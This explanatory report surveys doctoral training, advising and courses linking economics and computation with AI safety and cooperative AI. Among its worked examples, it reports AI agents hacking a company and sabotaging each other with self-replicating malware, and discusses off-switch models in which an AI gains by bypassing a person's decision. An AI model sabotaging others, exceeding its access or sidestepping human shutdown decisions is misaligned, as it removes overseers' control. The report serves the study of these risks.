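# Doctoral training and careers: from economics and computation to AI safety

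## The doctorate in economics and computation, and what safety organizations do

Economics and computation is a research field that combines computer science with game theory, market design and voting theory. Its researchers study what happens when parties with different aims interact under common rules, and how to compute the result. Examples include advertising auctions, elections and the matching of organ donors with recipients. AI safety is a separate, younger field of research and practice that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including work on making them do what people intend. Since about 2021, a small number of doctoral students in economics and computation have trained for safety work.

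### What a student learns in about five years

Each department sets its own courses, so the best common description of the subject comes from its main conference, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), which dates from 1999. EC's 2026 *Call for Papers* lists twenty-five topics for authors to choose from, ranging from auctions and fair division to econometrics and blockchain. No student masters all of them, but nearly all learn to work with equilibrium, incentives, the aggregation of preferences, computational complexity and proof.

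An equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. The textbook example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

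Students then learn how the answer changes with the rules. Suppose the two players meet again and again, and each values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one. Suppose also that each cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates afterwards. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) to a player. Defecting today brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). A player therefore gains nothing by defecting as long as γ is at least one third, so even rather impatient players can sustain cooperation. But a great many other outcomes are also equilibria of the repeated game, a general result called the folk theorem, and the players still have to settle on one.

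In mechanism design, researchers choose rules that lead self-interested participants to produce a desired outcome. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who values the item at $100 can do no better than bid $100. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. Bidding more could only make her win at a price above $100, and bidding less could only make her lose an item she could have bought for less than $100. This argument is a complete proof, and doctoral students each write hundreds of longer ones.

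Computational social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and of how hard the result is to compute. Incentives matter because voters can misreport their rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that every deterministic voting rule under which three or more candidates can win sometimes rewards a voter for lying, unless one voter dictates the result.

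Computer scientists contribute complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example from arms control, in which two opponents take turns giving up options and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. Deciding whether such a process can reach a good outcome is NP-hard in general. Students learn to ask how hard every proposal is to compute, since an equilibrium that nobody can compute is of limited use.

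### Theorems as the product, professorships as the usual job

By the end a student has a handful of conference papers containing theorems, algorithms or both. EC allows 18 pages of body text and an appendix of any length. The submission must contain every idea an expert needs to verify the central claims, which for a theory paper means the proofs. The organizers encourage but do not require authors to submit code and data. The ACM proceedings of the 2024 conference include "Pricing Shared Rides" and "On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms". Authors who want to publish later in an economics journal can publish a one-page abstract at EC, and can have EC's reviews sent on to journals such as *Econometrica*.

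The *Alumni* page of Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist who works on social choice, gives some evidence of the jobs graduates usually take. It lists eleven people who finished doctorates between 2016 and 2025. As of August 2026, nine of them held professorships or were due to start one, at universities including Berkeley, Cornell, MIT and Yale. The other two were a software engineer at Truera and an applied scientist at Uber. None had joined a safety organization or a company that trains leading AI models. The list covers one adviser's students at two very strong departments, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, so it surely overstates the share of graduates elsewhere who become professors.

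Professors can also work on safety. Nika Haghtalab and Nisarg Shah, both on Procaccia's list, co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a long report on how groups of AI systems can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude.

### Three kinds of employer

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A new PhD there usually joins a team and spends much of the time running experiments, which involves training or prompting a model, measuring how it behaves, then changing something and measuring again. Some of the work is closer to a doctorate in economics and computation. Two Google DeepMind researchers spoke in the 2025 seminar series of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research. Raphael Köster spoke about using neural networks as models of people in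 mechanism design, and Manon Revel spoke about AI in democratic deliberation. Two talks from one company are weak evidence of how many such posts exist.

A safety nonprofit is a non-commercial research organization whose main purpose is AI safety, such as the Alignment Research Center or Redwood Research. Its staff may develop theory, run experiments or examine what the companies have built. For example, in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises over six days to form their own understanding of what the agents had done. They took no payment from OpenAI. These were established researchers, and a recent graduate would more likely contribute analysis under their direction. Still, the case gives a fair idea of the pace, which is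 much faster than at EC, where a paper submitted in February gets its final decision in May.

Universities often hire new PhDs first as postdoctoral researchers, on fixed-term funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a grant of £166,370 for 2021 to 2023 that let Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford hire its first postdoc, Christian Schroeder de Witt. Professors have more freedom than postdocs to choose their research questions, and they also take on students. The Cooperative AI Lab at King's College London, which works on cooperation among AI systems and on alignment, normally recruits two or three doctoral students a year.

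Government bodies fit none of these descriptions. The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious example. It grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to Fernández Ashman (2026) in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

### Why safety researchers wanted these skills

One reason is that AI agents now work alongside one another. Anthropic researchers put several Claude agents into one shared codebase and gave them slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

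The experimenters arguably built the conflict in, since the code could not end up in both languages. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which the agents want almost the same thing. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower level, split evenly if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. From a tie at any level k above 0, dropping by one raises an agent's payoff from k + 2 to k + 3. The only equilibrium is a tie at 0, where each agent gets 2 and the people who wanted the service get nothing.

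So aligning each agent separately, even almost perfectly, does not guarantee a good result for the pair. A finer scale of quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small by comparison without changing the outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that standard learning algorithms would end up at this equilibrium if they use only the agent's own payoff. Whether agents built on language models behave like such learners is an empirical question.

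Bargaining raises related problems. In an example from Conitzer's lecture slides, one self-driving car asks another whether its occupant would pull over if tailgated. The second car answers evasively. The first takes this as a yes and demands the lane, and the second has to decide whether the threat is a bluff. Game theorists have studied credible threats for decades.

The other reason is that people disagree about how a model should behave. For example, three equally large groups of users might disagree about whether a model should answer a question about the dose of a medicine in full, answer it with a warning, or refuse. The first group prefers a full answer to a warning and a warning to a refusal. The second likes the warning best, then refusal, then the full answer. The third likes refusal best and the warning least, because they don't want a lecture with their answer. Two of the three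 groups then prefer the full answer to the warning, two prefer the warning to refusal, and two prefer refusal to the full answer. The model can't simply do what the majority wants, because whichever response it chooses, a majority prefers a different one.

Procaccia took up this kind of problem with a CAIF grant of $233,264 for 2024 and 2025. His project treats the model's behaviour as a policy to be chosen for a whole group, based on preferences learned from each member's actions. One of its methods is voting. Another picks the policy with the highest product of everyone's utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. Changing the scale on which one person's utility is measured can change which policy has the highest sum, but not which has the highest product. This is valuable because there is no common unit for how strongly different people feel. Suppose policy P gives two people utilities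 of 2 and 2, while Q gives them 5 and 0.5. Q has the higher sum and P the higher product. If the second person's utility is measured on a scale ten times as large, her preferences stay the same, but P becomes 2 and 20, and Q becomes 5 and 5. P now has both the higher sum and the higher product. The grant also covers testing how hard the methods are to compute and how people judge the resulting behaviour.

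Social choice theorists have begun to treat such questions as part of their field. Peters (2026) listed the intersection with artificial intelligence among the themes in a *Call for Papers* for a workshop at that year's EC.

### From a workshop paper to a laboratory, 2020–2023

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are good for all when their interests partly conflict. The name comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a paper for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues listed game theory and social choice among the areas they wanted to connect. They sorted the capabilities that cooperation requires into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. In one of their examples, a car that needs to cross several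 busy lanes depends on another driver to make room, and that driver will do so only if the car can commit to moving on and not staying in the gap. Seven of the eight authors were at DeepMind, and they wrote as admirers of deep learning. They stressed the need for training environments in which agents could learn to cooperate and researchers could measure whether the agents had done so.

On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors published a commentary in *Nature* that, according to the University of Waterloo's summary, urged AI researchers to work with economists, lawyers, psychologists and political scientists. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Companies House lists the foundation's incorporation date as 30 June 2021 (company number 13485176), and the Charity Commission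 lists its registration as a charity on 12 December 2022.

CAIF's first major grant, of $500,000, went to Vincent Conitzer, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2006 and become a professor at Duke. In February 2022, Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* announced that he would return that autumn to lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). CAIF's funder, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, gave the lab another $3 million, most of its funding. The plan included doctoral training from the start. CAIF's *Announcements* encouraged prospective students to apply to Carnegie Mellon and work at FOCAL under Conitzer's supervision.

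At the time, Conitzer told the university that independent AI systems did not yet interact much but that he expected this to change. Conitzer (2023), in a talk also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, described two Amazon sellers whose programs set the price of a book about flies. One program set its price slightly below the competitor's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the competitor's. Each full round raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and the book reached about $24 million. Better programming would have prevented this, but removing the incentive to undercut in the quality game requires changing the game itself.

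In their 2023 agenda paper, Conitzer and Oesterheld, a member of his lab, argue that game theory is the natural theoretical basis for cooperative AI but needs new work before it fits advanced AI. They start with repeated play and disarmament, which make sense for people, then turn to situations peculiar to software, such as agents that face copies of themselves or read each other's source code before acting. They also concede that cooperation is sometimes harmful. Pricing programs that learn to cooperate with each other are a cartel, and some proposed safety methods depend on AI systems competing. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer*, he warns that many of researchers' intuitions about game and decision theory start to fall short once agents stop resembling humans, which matters for anyone with conventional training.

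### Core and adjacent graduates

Any count of people who moved from this field into safety depends on how the field is defined. This report classifies graduates by their doctoral thesis. Core graduates wrote theses in game theory, mechanism design or social choice. Adjacent graduates wrote theses in a nearby subject, such as multi-agent learning, and used game theory in them. Anyone else is in neither group, even if they now work on cooperative AI.

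Two students in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* illustrate the difference between core and adjacent graduates. Emanuel Tewolde, a student of Conitzer's at FOCAL, works on algorithmic game theory and on learning among several agents. His website lists optimization, complexity theory, learning in games and deep learning as his methods. A thesis on algorithmic game theory would make him a core graduate even if it used deep learning, because the classification depends on the subject rather than the methods. Daphne Cornelisse, at New York University, builds agents that behave like humans, using reinforcement learning (training by reward), generative modelling and cognitive science. Cornelisse will be an adjacent graduate if game theory has a part in the doctoral thesis; having studied cooperative game theory for a master's degree does not count.

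The rule is crude. It leaves out people who learned game theory after the doctorate, and some theses are borderline cases. But it relies on a thesis written before the job, so nobody is counted merely because they ended up in AI safety.

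## Co-advising between game theorists and safety researchers

A doctoral adviser suggests problems, reads drafts, makes introductions and often pays the student's salary. Few professors know both game theory and the technical side of AI safety well, so some students have two advisers, which is called co-advising.

Doctoral students in cooperative AI often have two advisers, but rarely a game theorist and a safety researcher. The Cooperative AI Foundation published short biographies of 16 doctoral fellows in January 2025, and its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* has another 14. Of these 30 fellows, 18 name a doctoral supervisor, and nine of those name two. Only Mark Bedaywi at Berkeley and Michelle Si at Harvard have one adviser from economics and computation and one from another field.

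### How a student gets a second adviser

In most American computer science departments, a student needs a professor who agrees to supervise them, and a co-adviser is a second professor who does the same. A student can have both from the start. Bedaywi, for example, named both of his on his website when he began his doctorate in August 2024. Others change direction later. Rohin Shah began a Berkeley doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important.

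The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a Berkeley research center founded by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Its *Our People* page lists Russell as one of two advisers for at least seven current and former doctoral students. The center's faculty include Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who once chaired the professional group behind the EC conference. A center like this probably makes a second adviser easier to find, because the professors already know one another. The second adviser can also work at a company. Claude Formanek, a doctoral candidate in Cape Town, has one supervisor at the university and another at the company InstaDeep.

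An adviser's research grant, teaching or a fellowship usually pays for an American doctorate. Niklas Lauffer writes in *About me* that a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation funded his doctorate at Berkeley. He also held a CAIF fellowship and taught on Berkeley's introductory AI course in 2022 and 2026. A fellowship matters more to a student with two advisers than to most, since a grant for one professor's project may not cover work on the other's subject.

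The advisers have the first say on the topic. Typically the student then presents a research plan to a small committee of professors, and a committee of three or more must later approve the finished thesis. Co-advisers normally sit on this second committee, together with at least one professor who did not supervise the work. In Britain, the thesis is judged only by examiners who did not supervise it. This includes Oxford, where two of the 2025 fellows have two supervisors each.

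### Who supervises whom

Bedaywi's advisers are Russell and Nika Haghtalab, whom CHAI lists as an affiliate. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, Haghtalab works on the theory of machine learning and on algorithmic economics, including how learning algorithms perform when the people around them respond to incentives. She also had two advisers at Carnegie Mellon, Avrim Blum and Ariel Procaccia. Working between two fields did not hurt her standing in either, at least in her case. Her thesis on learning "by the People, for the People" won the School of Computer Science's dissertation award and an honorable mention from the economics and computation community.

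In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student with three advisers including Russell, published "The Off-Switch Game" with them. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case she is in and stops the robot only in the bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that is designed to serve the person but is unsure what she wants therefore has a reason to let her switch it off.

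A student of game theory will recognize this as a problem about information. Unlike in mechanism design, where the designer sets only the rules, the designer here also chooses what one of the players is trying to achieve.

Si's advisers at Harvard are Procaccia and Finale Doshi-Velez, a machine learning researcher. In February 2026 Si was a first-year student working on ways to formalize consensus and on learning people's preferences to set rules for high-stakes decisions. This work combines social choice with machine learning more than with safety, although it bears on whose preferences an AI system should follow.

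Russell and Sanjit Seshia co-advised Lauffer. Seshia works on formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Lauffer lists CHAI and Learn & Verify as his groups from 2021 and gives May 2026 as the end of his doctorate. Neither adviser is mainly a game theorist, but the case is useful here because the co-advising lasted long enough to leave a record.

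Two more of Russell's students have interests close to game theory. Anand Siththaranjan, co-advised by the control theorist Claire Tomlin, draws on both economics and control theory. Hanlin Zhu, co-advised by Jiantao Jiao, works on reinforcement learning theory and is interested in mechanism design.

### Committees, mentors and co-authors

A doctoral committee can span two fields even if the student doesn't have an adviser in each. Andreas Haupt finished a doctorate in engineering-economic systems at MIT in February 2025, and Foresight Institute's *Andreas Haupt* describes his committee as evenly split between economics and computer science. Committee members judge a thesis and may advise on it, but they don't necessarily meet the student every week or fund the work. As a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, Haupt then had advisers from both fields, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer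 scientist Sanmi Koyejo.

At MIT he also wrote papers with Hadfield-Menell, by then a professor there. One of them, "Recommending to Strategic Users", is about people who choose what to click on partly to influence what a recommendation system shows them later. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists it under 2023, and it is a good example of a safety research group working on a game theory question. Writing papers together does not mean that Hadfield-Menell was his adviser.

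The largest case of co-authorship is the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues. It has 44 authors, including Haghtalab, Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and Lauffer, who led its sections on coordination. Treating co-authorship as supervision would wrongly count dozens of them as advisers.

Mentoring is looser still, because the mentor can influence someone's research a great deal but has no formal responsibility for the thesis. Procaccia mentored Ratip Emin Berker at Harvard, before Berker started a doctorate with Conitzer. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student in Texas with interests in algorithmic game theory, was a visiting scholar at Conitzer's laboratory. Ben Plaut went to CHAI after a Stanford doctorate under Ashish Goel, and Russell mentors him there as a postdoc.

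A doctoral student can also join a lab at another university. Normativity Lab's *Lab Members* page lists Shuhui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at the University of Waterloo who works on game theory and cooperative AI. The lab's head, Gillian Hadfield, is at Johns Hopkins. Other members include a visiting doctoral student in law and a postdoc who works on natural language processing.

### FOCAL's single adviser

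At FOCAL, his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, the game theorist Conitzer supervises students who already study cooperation among AI systems. Emanuel Tewolde and Berker named him as their only adviser in January 2025. FOCAL also advertised a postdoctoral position when it was founded.

The Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld*, an undated profile of a member of its 2023 class, lists Oesterheld as both a doctoral student and assistant director of the FOCAL laboratory. His thesis research was on the safety of interactions between AI agents with conflicting objectives, which was also the laboratory's focus.

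Conitzer covers more fields than most single advisers, with courtesy or affiliate appointments at Carnegie Mellon University in machine learning, philosophy and the business school. His students also work with other professors. Tewolde, Berker and Conitzer wrote "The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games" (2025) with Ioannis Anagnostides and Tuomas Sandholm, another Carnegie Mellon game theorist. The paper concerns how much a player gains from remembering what happened earlier in a game. This fairly classical question applies directly to the design of AI agents, because a designer can decide what an agent remembers.

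Berker wants to achieve cooperation even when the number of agents isn't known in advance. This is also a natural question about software, since anyone with a program can run more copies of it. A student whose only adviser is a conventional game theorist might need a second adviser to suggest such topics, but at FOCAL they are the main topics of research. A drawback may be less day-to-day supervision in running experiments on large models, though neither student reports this.

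### Did two advisers change the papers?

Lauffer has the longer record. dblp's *Niklas Lauffer*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists nine separate papers from 2022 to 2025.

| Advisers among the authors | Papers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seshia only | 4 | Describing tasks exactly and dividing them into parts |
| Russell only | 1 | What an agent must know about its partners |
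| Both | 1 | Training agents that cope with unfamiliar partners |
| Neither | 3 | A cooperation benchmark, the multi-agent risks report and a coding benchmark |

Three of the four papers with Seshia use finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves among a fixed set of states as events occur. It can express an instruction such as "fetch the key, then open the door" precisely enough for software to check whether an agent has obeyed it. The fourth paper is about dividing a team's task among its members.

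"Who Needs to Know?" (2023), written with Russell alone, looks for the least an agent must know about others to coordinate with them as well as possible. For example, a driver has to know which side of the road other drivers use, but not what they are listening to. The paper is more clearly game theory than most of the automata papers.

The two advisers first appear together on one of Lauffer's papers in November 2025, in his fifth year. The paper introduces a training method called rational policy gradient. Researchers often make game-playing agents more robust by training an opponent to find their weaknesses. This fails in cooperative games, because the "opponent" is a partner and can sabotage the task, which reveals nothing useful about the other agent. The new method restricts the partner to behaviour that would be the best choice with at least one possible teammate.

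For about four years, joint supervision produced two mostly separate lines of work. Ameesh Shah is an author on papers from both lines and on the joint paper, which suggests that colleagues also helped connect them. The advisers probably influenced which problems Lauffer chose, but he already had relevant background. As an undergraduate in Texas, he worked with Ufuk Topcu on formal methods, control and learning. In *Publications*, Lauffer also lists a paper with Topcu and others on learning in Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

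Less information is available about Bedaywi. The bibliography page *Mark Bedaywi* has four entries from 2024 and 2025. Two are about switching off an AI system, one is about voting on public budgets, and one is about faster reinforcement learning.

He wrote the budget paper, which belongs to computational social choice, with Bailey Flanigan, Mohamad Latifian and Nisarg Shah, not with either of his advisers. The paper studies distortion, the welfare that a voting rule can lose because ballots don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose a town can afford either a playground or a clinic. Sixty residents would get a benefit of 3 from the playground and 2 from the clinic, while the other forty would get nothing from the playground and 5 from the clinic. The playground wins by 60 votes to 40, although its total benefit is 180 and the clinic's would be 320.

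The "public-spirited" voters of the title also care about everyone else. If each voter weighs her own benefit and the average benefit equally, the sixty value the playground at (3 + 1.8)/2 = 2.4 and the clinic at (2 + 3.2)/2 = 2.6, so they switch to the clinic and it wins.

The off-switch papers take up the game from Russell's group but allow the AI system to know things that the person does not. Suppose the robot can tell whether an action is worth 10 or −10, while the person knows only that there is a 40 per cent chance that it is good. If the robot always waits for her decision, she always refuses, because the action is worth −2 on average, and the result is 0. If it acts at once in the good case and waits only in the bad one, the average result is 0.4 × 10 = 4. So even a robot designed purely to serve her can do better by sometimes bypassing her decision, which is troubling for anyone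 relying on the original argument.

Both strands were present by February 2025, when the budget paper and one of the off-switch papers appeared at the same conference. Bedaywi had been a doctoral student for about six months by then, and much of the work on a conference paper is done well before it appears, so joint supervision can hardly explain the combination.

Students often choose advisers because of what they already want to study. Before Bedaywi left for Berkeley, the University of Toronto's *Graduation Spotlight* reported that he was interested in AI safety and planned to devote his dissertation and career to finding and fixing the harms that AI systems can cause. Si had already interned with an economics and computation team at Microsoft Research. Students can also combine the two fields without having an adviser from each. Arnaud Fickinger, supervised by Russell, has worked on bringing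 social choice into assistance games, in which an AI system helps people whose goals it doesn't fully know.

Based on this evidence, I think the pairing of advisors followed both students' interests and gave them expert help with each interest.

Neither student publicly reports trouble with two literatures, two publishing cultures or divided attention. This is weak evidence that all went smoothly, because students are unlikely to criticize their advisers in fellowship biographies. The only difficulty on record concerns the small size of the subfield. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* of July 2026, Lauffer said that it can be hard to find people working on similar problems with similar technical approaches. Meeting other fellows at conferences and over Zoom helped. He advises newcomers to write a thoughtful email to a graduate student or early-career researcher in the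 area, and to find a concrete project they can contribute to.

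## University and online courses

Students without an adviser in cooperative AI can still take a course in it. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo taught one in early 2025, and the National University of Singapore did so that autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation also runs an online introductory course.

### The standard course in game theory

Computer scientists usually learn game theory through lectures and problem sets. Conitzer taught one such course, "Computational Microeconomics: Game Theory, Social Choice, and Mechanism Design", at Duke in 2016. The website for Columbia University's course *Algorithmic Game Theory for OR* lists it with similar courses at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. Rutgers University thanks Conitzer, Procaccia and five others for helping to develop its course.

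A lecture on regret from Stanford University's *Computational Game Theory with Applications to AI and ML* (spring 2026) gives an idea of the level. A player has no regret if, over many rounds, she does about as well as she would have done with the best single action in hindsight. A stricter condition, no swap regret, requires that she also couldn't have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I played A, play B instead". If all players meet the stricter condition, their play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. The lecture covers how to turn a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret algorithm. A student who can follow the proof can draw definite conclusions about learning agents while knowing very little about how they work inside.

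Students practice through homework. At Stanford, the fourth problem set was due on 6 May. Students at Brown University get weekly written exercises and also spend two hours a week programming in pairs in a lab.

### What changed at Waterloo

Kate Larson's course at the University of Waterloo covers multiagent systems, in which several people or programs interact, and has changed a great deal over the years. In 2010 it covered types of games, how to compute their solutions, social choice, mechanism design, auctions, coalitions and learning among agents. The 2016 edition concentrated on social choice, incentives and ways of combining information from many people. Neither list of topics included alignment.

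By winter 2025 the graded homework was gone. The University of Waterloo's *Schedule & Reading List* (2025) lists two introductory sessions followed by nineteen research papers, usually two a week. Seven of the papers are about alignment.

The January and February papers are about cooperation and strategy. In one experiment, language model agents share a resource such as a fishery and must avoid exhausting it. Another paper is about an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may later break them. For mechanism design, students read a paper by Duetting and colleagues about auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the text a language model writes.

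The March sessions amount to a short course on social choice and alignment. Companies train language models partly by having people pick the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they pick. Anand Siththaranjan, one of Russell's students, and colleagues proved that when people disagree for reasons the data don't record, the usual training method behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 people rank answer A first, B second and C third, while 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so the model learns to prefer B even though a majority ranks A first.

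In the same week, students read Munos and colleagues, who treat training as a game. They look for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. In the earlier medicine dose example, no single response passes this test, because each one loses to another. A model that gives each of the three responses a third of the time does pass, because it wins as often as it loses against any fixed response. However, people may not want a medical question answered at random. Students who have taken social choice will immediately recognize the problem in both papers.

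In the University of Waterloo's *CS886* (2025), the research project counts for 40 per cent of the grade, presentations for 20, critiques for 16, and written reviews and participation for 12 each. Students submit reviews of both of the week's papers, of up to 1,000 words each, by 7 a.m. on the day of the class. Larson forbids them to use language models for the reviews, which are meant to make them think critically about what they read.

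In the University of Waterloo's *CS 886* (2025), after a student presents a paper, others respond for ten minutes on its assumptions, limits and connections to other research. These critiques are less familiar to computer scientists, but Larson told the class in the opening slides that some economics workshops do the same.

For the project, students usually work in pairs on an original question about cooperation, coordination or alignment. They write up to twelve pages in the format of ICML, a large machine learning conference. They can prove a theorem, but the course doesn't require one.

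### Singapore and the online introduction

Tan Zhi Xuan's seminar in Singapore, CS6101, begins with theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants, and inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goal from her actions. For example, someone who walks past two open cafés to reach a third probably wants something that only the third one sells. The seminar then covers assistance, teamwork, communication and teaching, and later norms, institutions and negotiation among agents with different goals.

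The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2025) expects seminar students to know basic probability and machine learning. They answer questions on the readings each week and present at least one paper. Only new doctoral students taking the seminar for credit get a grade, either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The final project is optional for most people but compulsory for anyone who hopes to join Xuan's research group, so the seminar is partly a trial for a place there.

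The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* takes less time and assumes much less prior knowledge. The summer 2026 course is scheduled for 6 July to 28 August. Participants spend about five hours a week on it for eight weeks, including a weekly 90-minute discussion with someone who works in the field. After a general introduction, they study game theory, large systems of agents, cooperative agents, infrastructure for cooperation and the use of AI to help people cooperate. The last two weeks cover how such work could backfire and which problems to prioritise, neither of which has a session on Waterloo's reading list.

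One learning goal for the first week, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?*, is to be able to explain why alignment may not be enough for safety when there are many agents. Students of economics and computation will find this goal easy to accept. Game theory comes next, mostly without mathematics. In Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, participants rank situations from most cooperative to most competitive, including a street market, a team of warehouse robots and a group of people fishing from one lake. An optional exercise is to write the fishing example as a Markov game, in which the players' actions change the state of the world from one round to the next. The state would include the number of fish left, and each action would be a catch. This exercise would be ordinary homework in a standard course.

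The material on agents that learn is more demanding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* introduces opponent shaping with an example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they go together to her favourite, 1 if they go together to the other, and 0 if they split up. If the Bach lover learns by trial and error, and the Stravinsky lover knows this and always chooses Stravinsky, the Bach lover never gets a reward for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too. Finding the best response to how a friend learns, as the Stravinsky lover does here, is a different problem from finding the best response to what the friend currently does.

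Participants then have half an hour to consider what happens if both friends try this, each modelling the other's model of her. Larson's students read about the same idea in a 2018 paper by Foerster and colleagues, which writes out the learning algorithm.

According to *How to Engage with the Curriculum* by the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), most of the curriculum's required material has no prerequisites, but most of the optional material does. A doctoral student in game theory would therefore probably get more from the optional papers. CAIF still describes the curriculum as a beta version. An earlier online course, BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, was also unfinished in 2025.

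### A safety course that starts from machine learning

Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton University, *COS 598A* (spring 2025), has a quite different focus. Students spend three weeks on how to specify what a model should do and how to keep people from misusing it. They then study interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), followed by monitoring, testing and governance. One week's session covers multi-agent systems, and its suggested readings include the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues.

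Game theory also appears in other weeks. Students could choose a paper by Andreas Haupt and colleagues on formal contracts between learning agents, or one by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on a game in which a robot has to learn what a person wants, but neither was required.

Debates count for 35 per cent of the grade, participation for 15 and a project for 50. In a full debate panel, one student presents a paper, two attack it and two defend it, much as reviewers at a conference might. The critics have to be specific, so if they find the experiments unconvincing, they must say which experiments are missing. The project proposal is written like a short grant application, with a hypothesis, data, measurements and any pilot results.

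The table compares Larson's 2010 course, as an example of the standard kind, with her 2025 seminar and Henderson's.

| Topic | Standard game theory (Waterloo, 2010) | Cooperative AI (Waterloo, 2025) | Machine-learning-led safety (Princeton, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium and how to compute it | Main topic | Introductory session | No session |
| Auctions and mechanism design | Main topic | One week | No session |
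| Voting and social choice | Main topic | One week, and again under alignment | "Whose values?" within one session |
| Learning among agents | One topic | Introduction and one week | Part of one session |
| Training on human feedback | Not listed | Two weeks | Part of one session |
| Interpretability | Not listed | No session | One session |
| Attacks, monitoring and testing | Not listed | One paper that tests language models | Three sessions |
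| Law, governance and economic effects | Not listed | No session | Two sessions |

Larson's 2025 seminar would teach a game theorist how companies train models on human feedback, but not how to examine a model's internals or break its safeguards. Someone who took only Henderson's course might never compute an equilibrium. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, calls a thorough grounding in both game theory and agent learning essential, which probably means taking at least two courses.

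Another Carnegie Mellon course, *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), partly combines them. Students use no-regret algorithms to compute equilibria and later study how to train language models on people's preferences. The course is mainly theoretical. Two homeworks in which small groups implement the methods make up 30 per cent of the grade, which is a modest amount of programming for someone who wants a career running experiments.

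### Carnegie Mellon and program equilibrium

Conitzer's laboratory, FOCAL, ran a course called "Foundations of Cooperative AI" in spring 2025. The laboratory's home page describes the course only as "a bit broader" than its research. Conitzer and Oesterheld's research agenda has the same title, but the students may have read something quite different.

The laboratory's research includes program equilibrium, a topic that none of the nineteen Waterloo papers covers. In this setting, each of two players submits a computer program that chooses an action for her, and each program can read the other's source code. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

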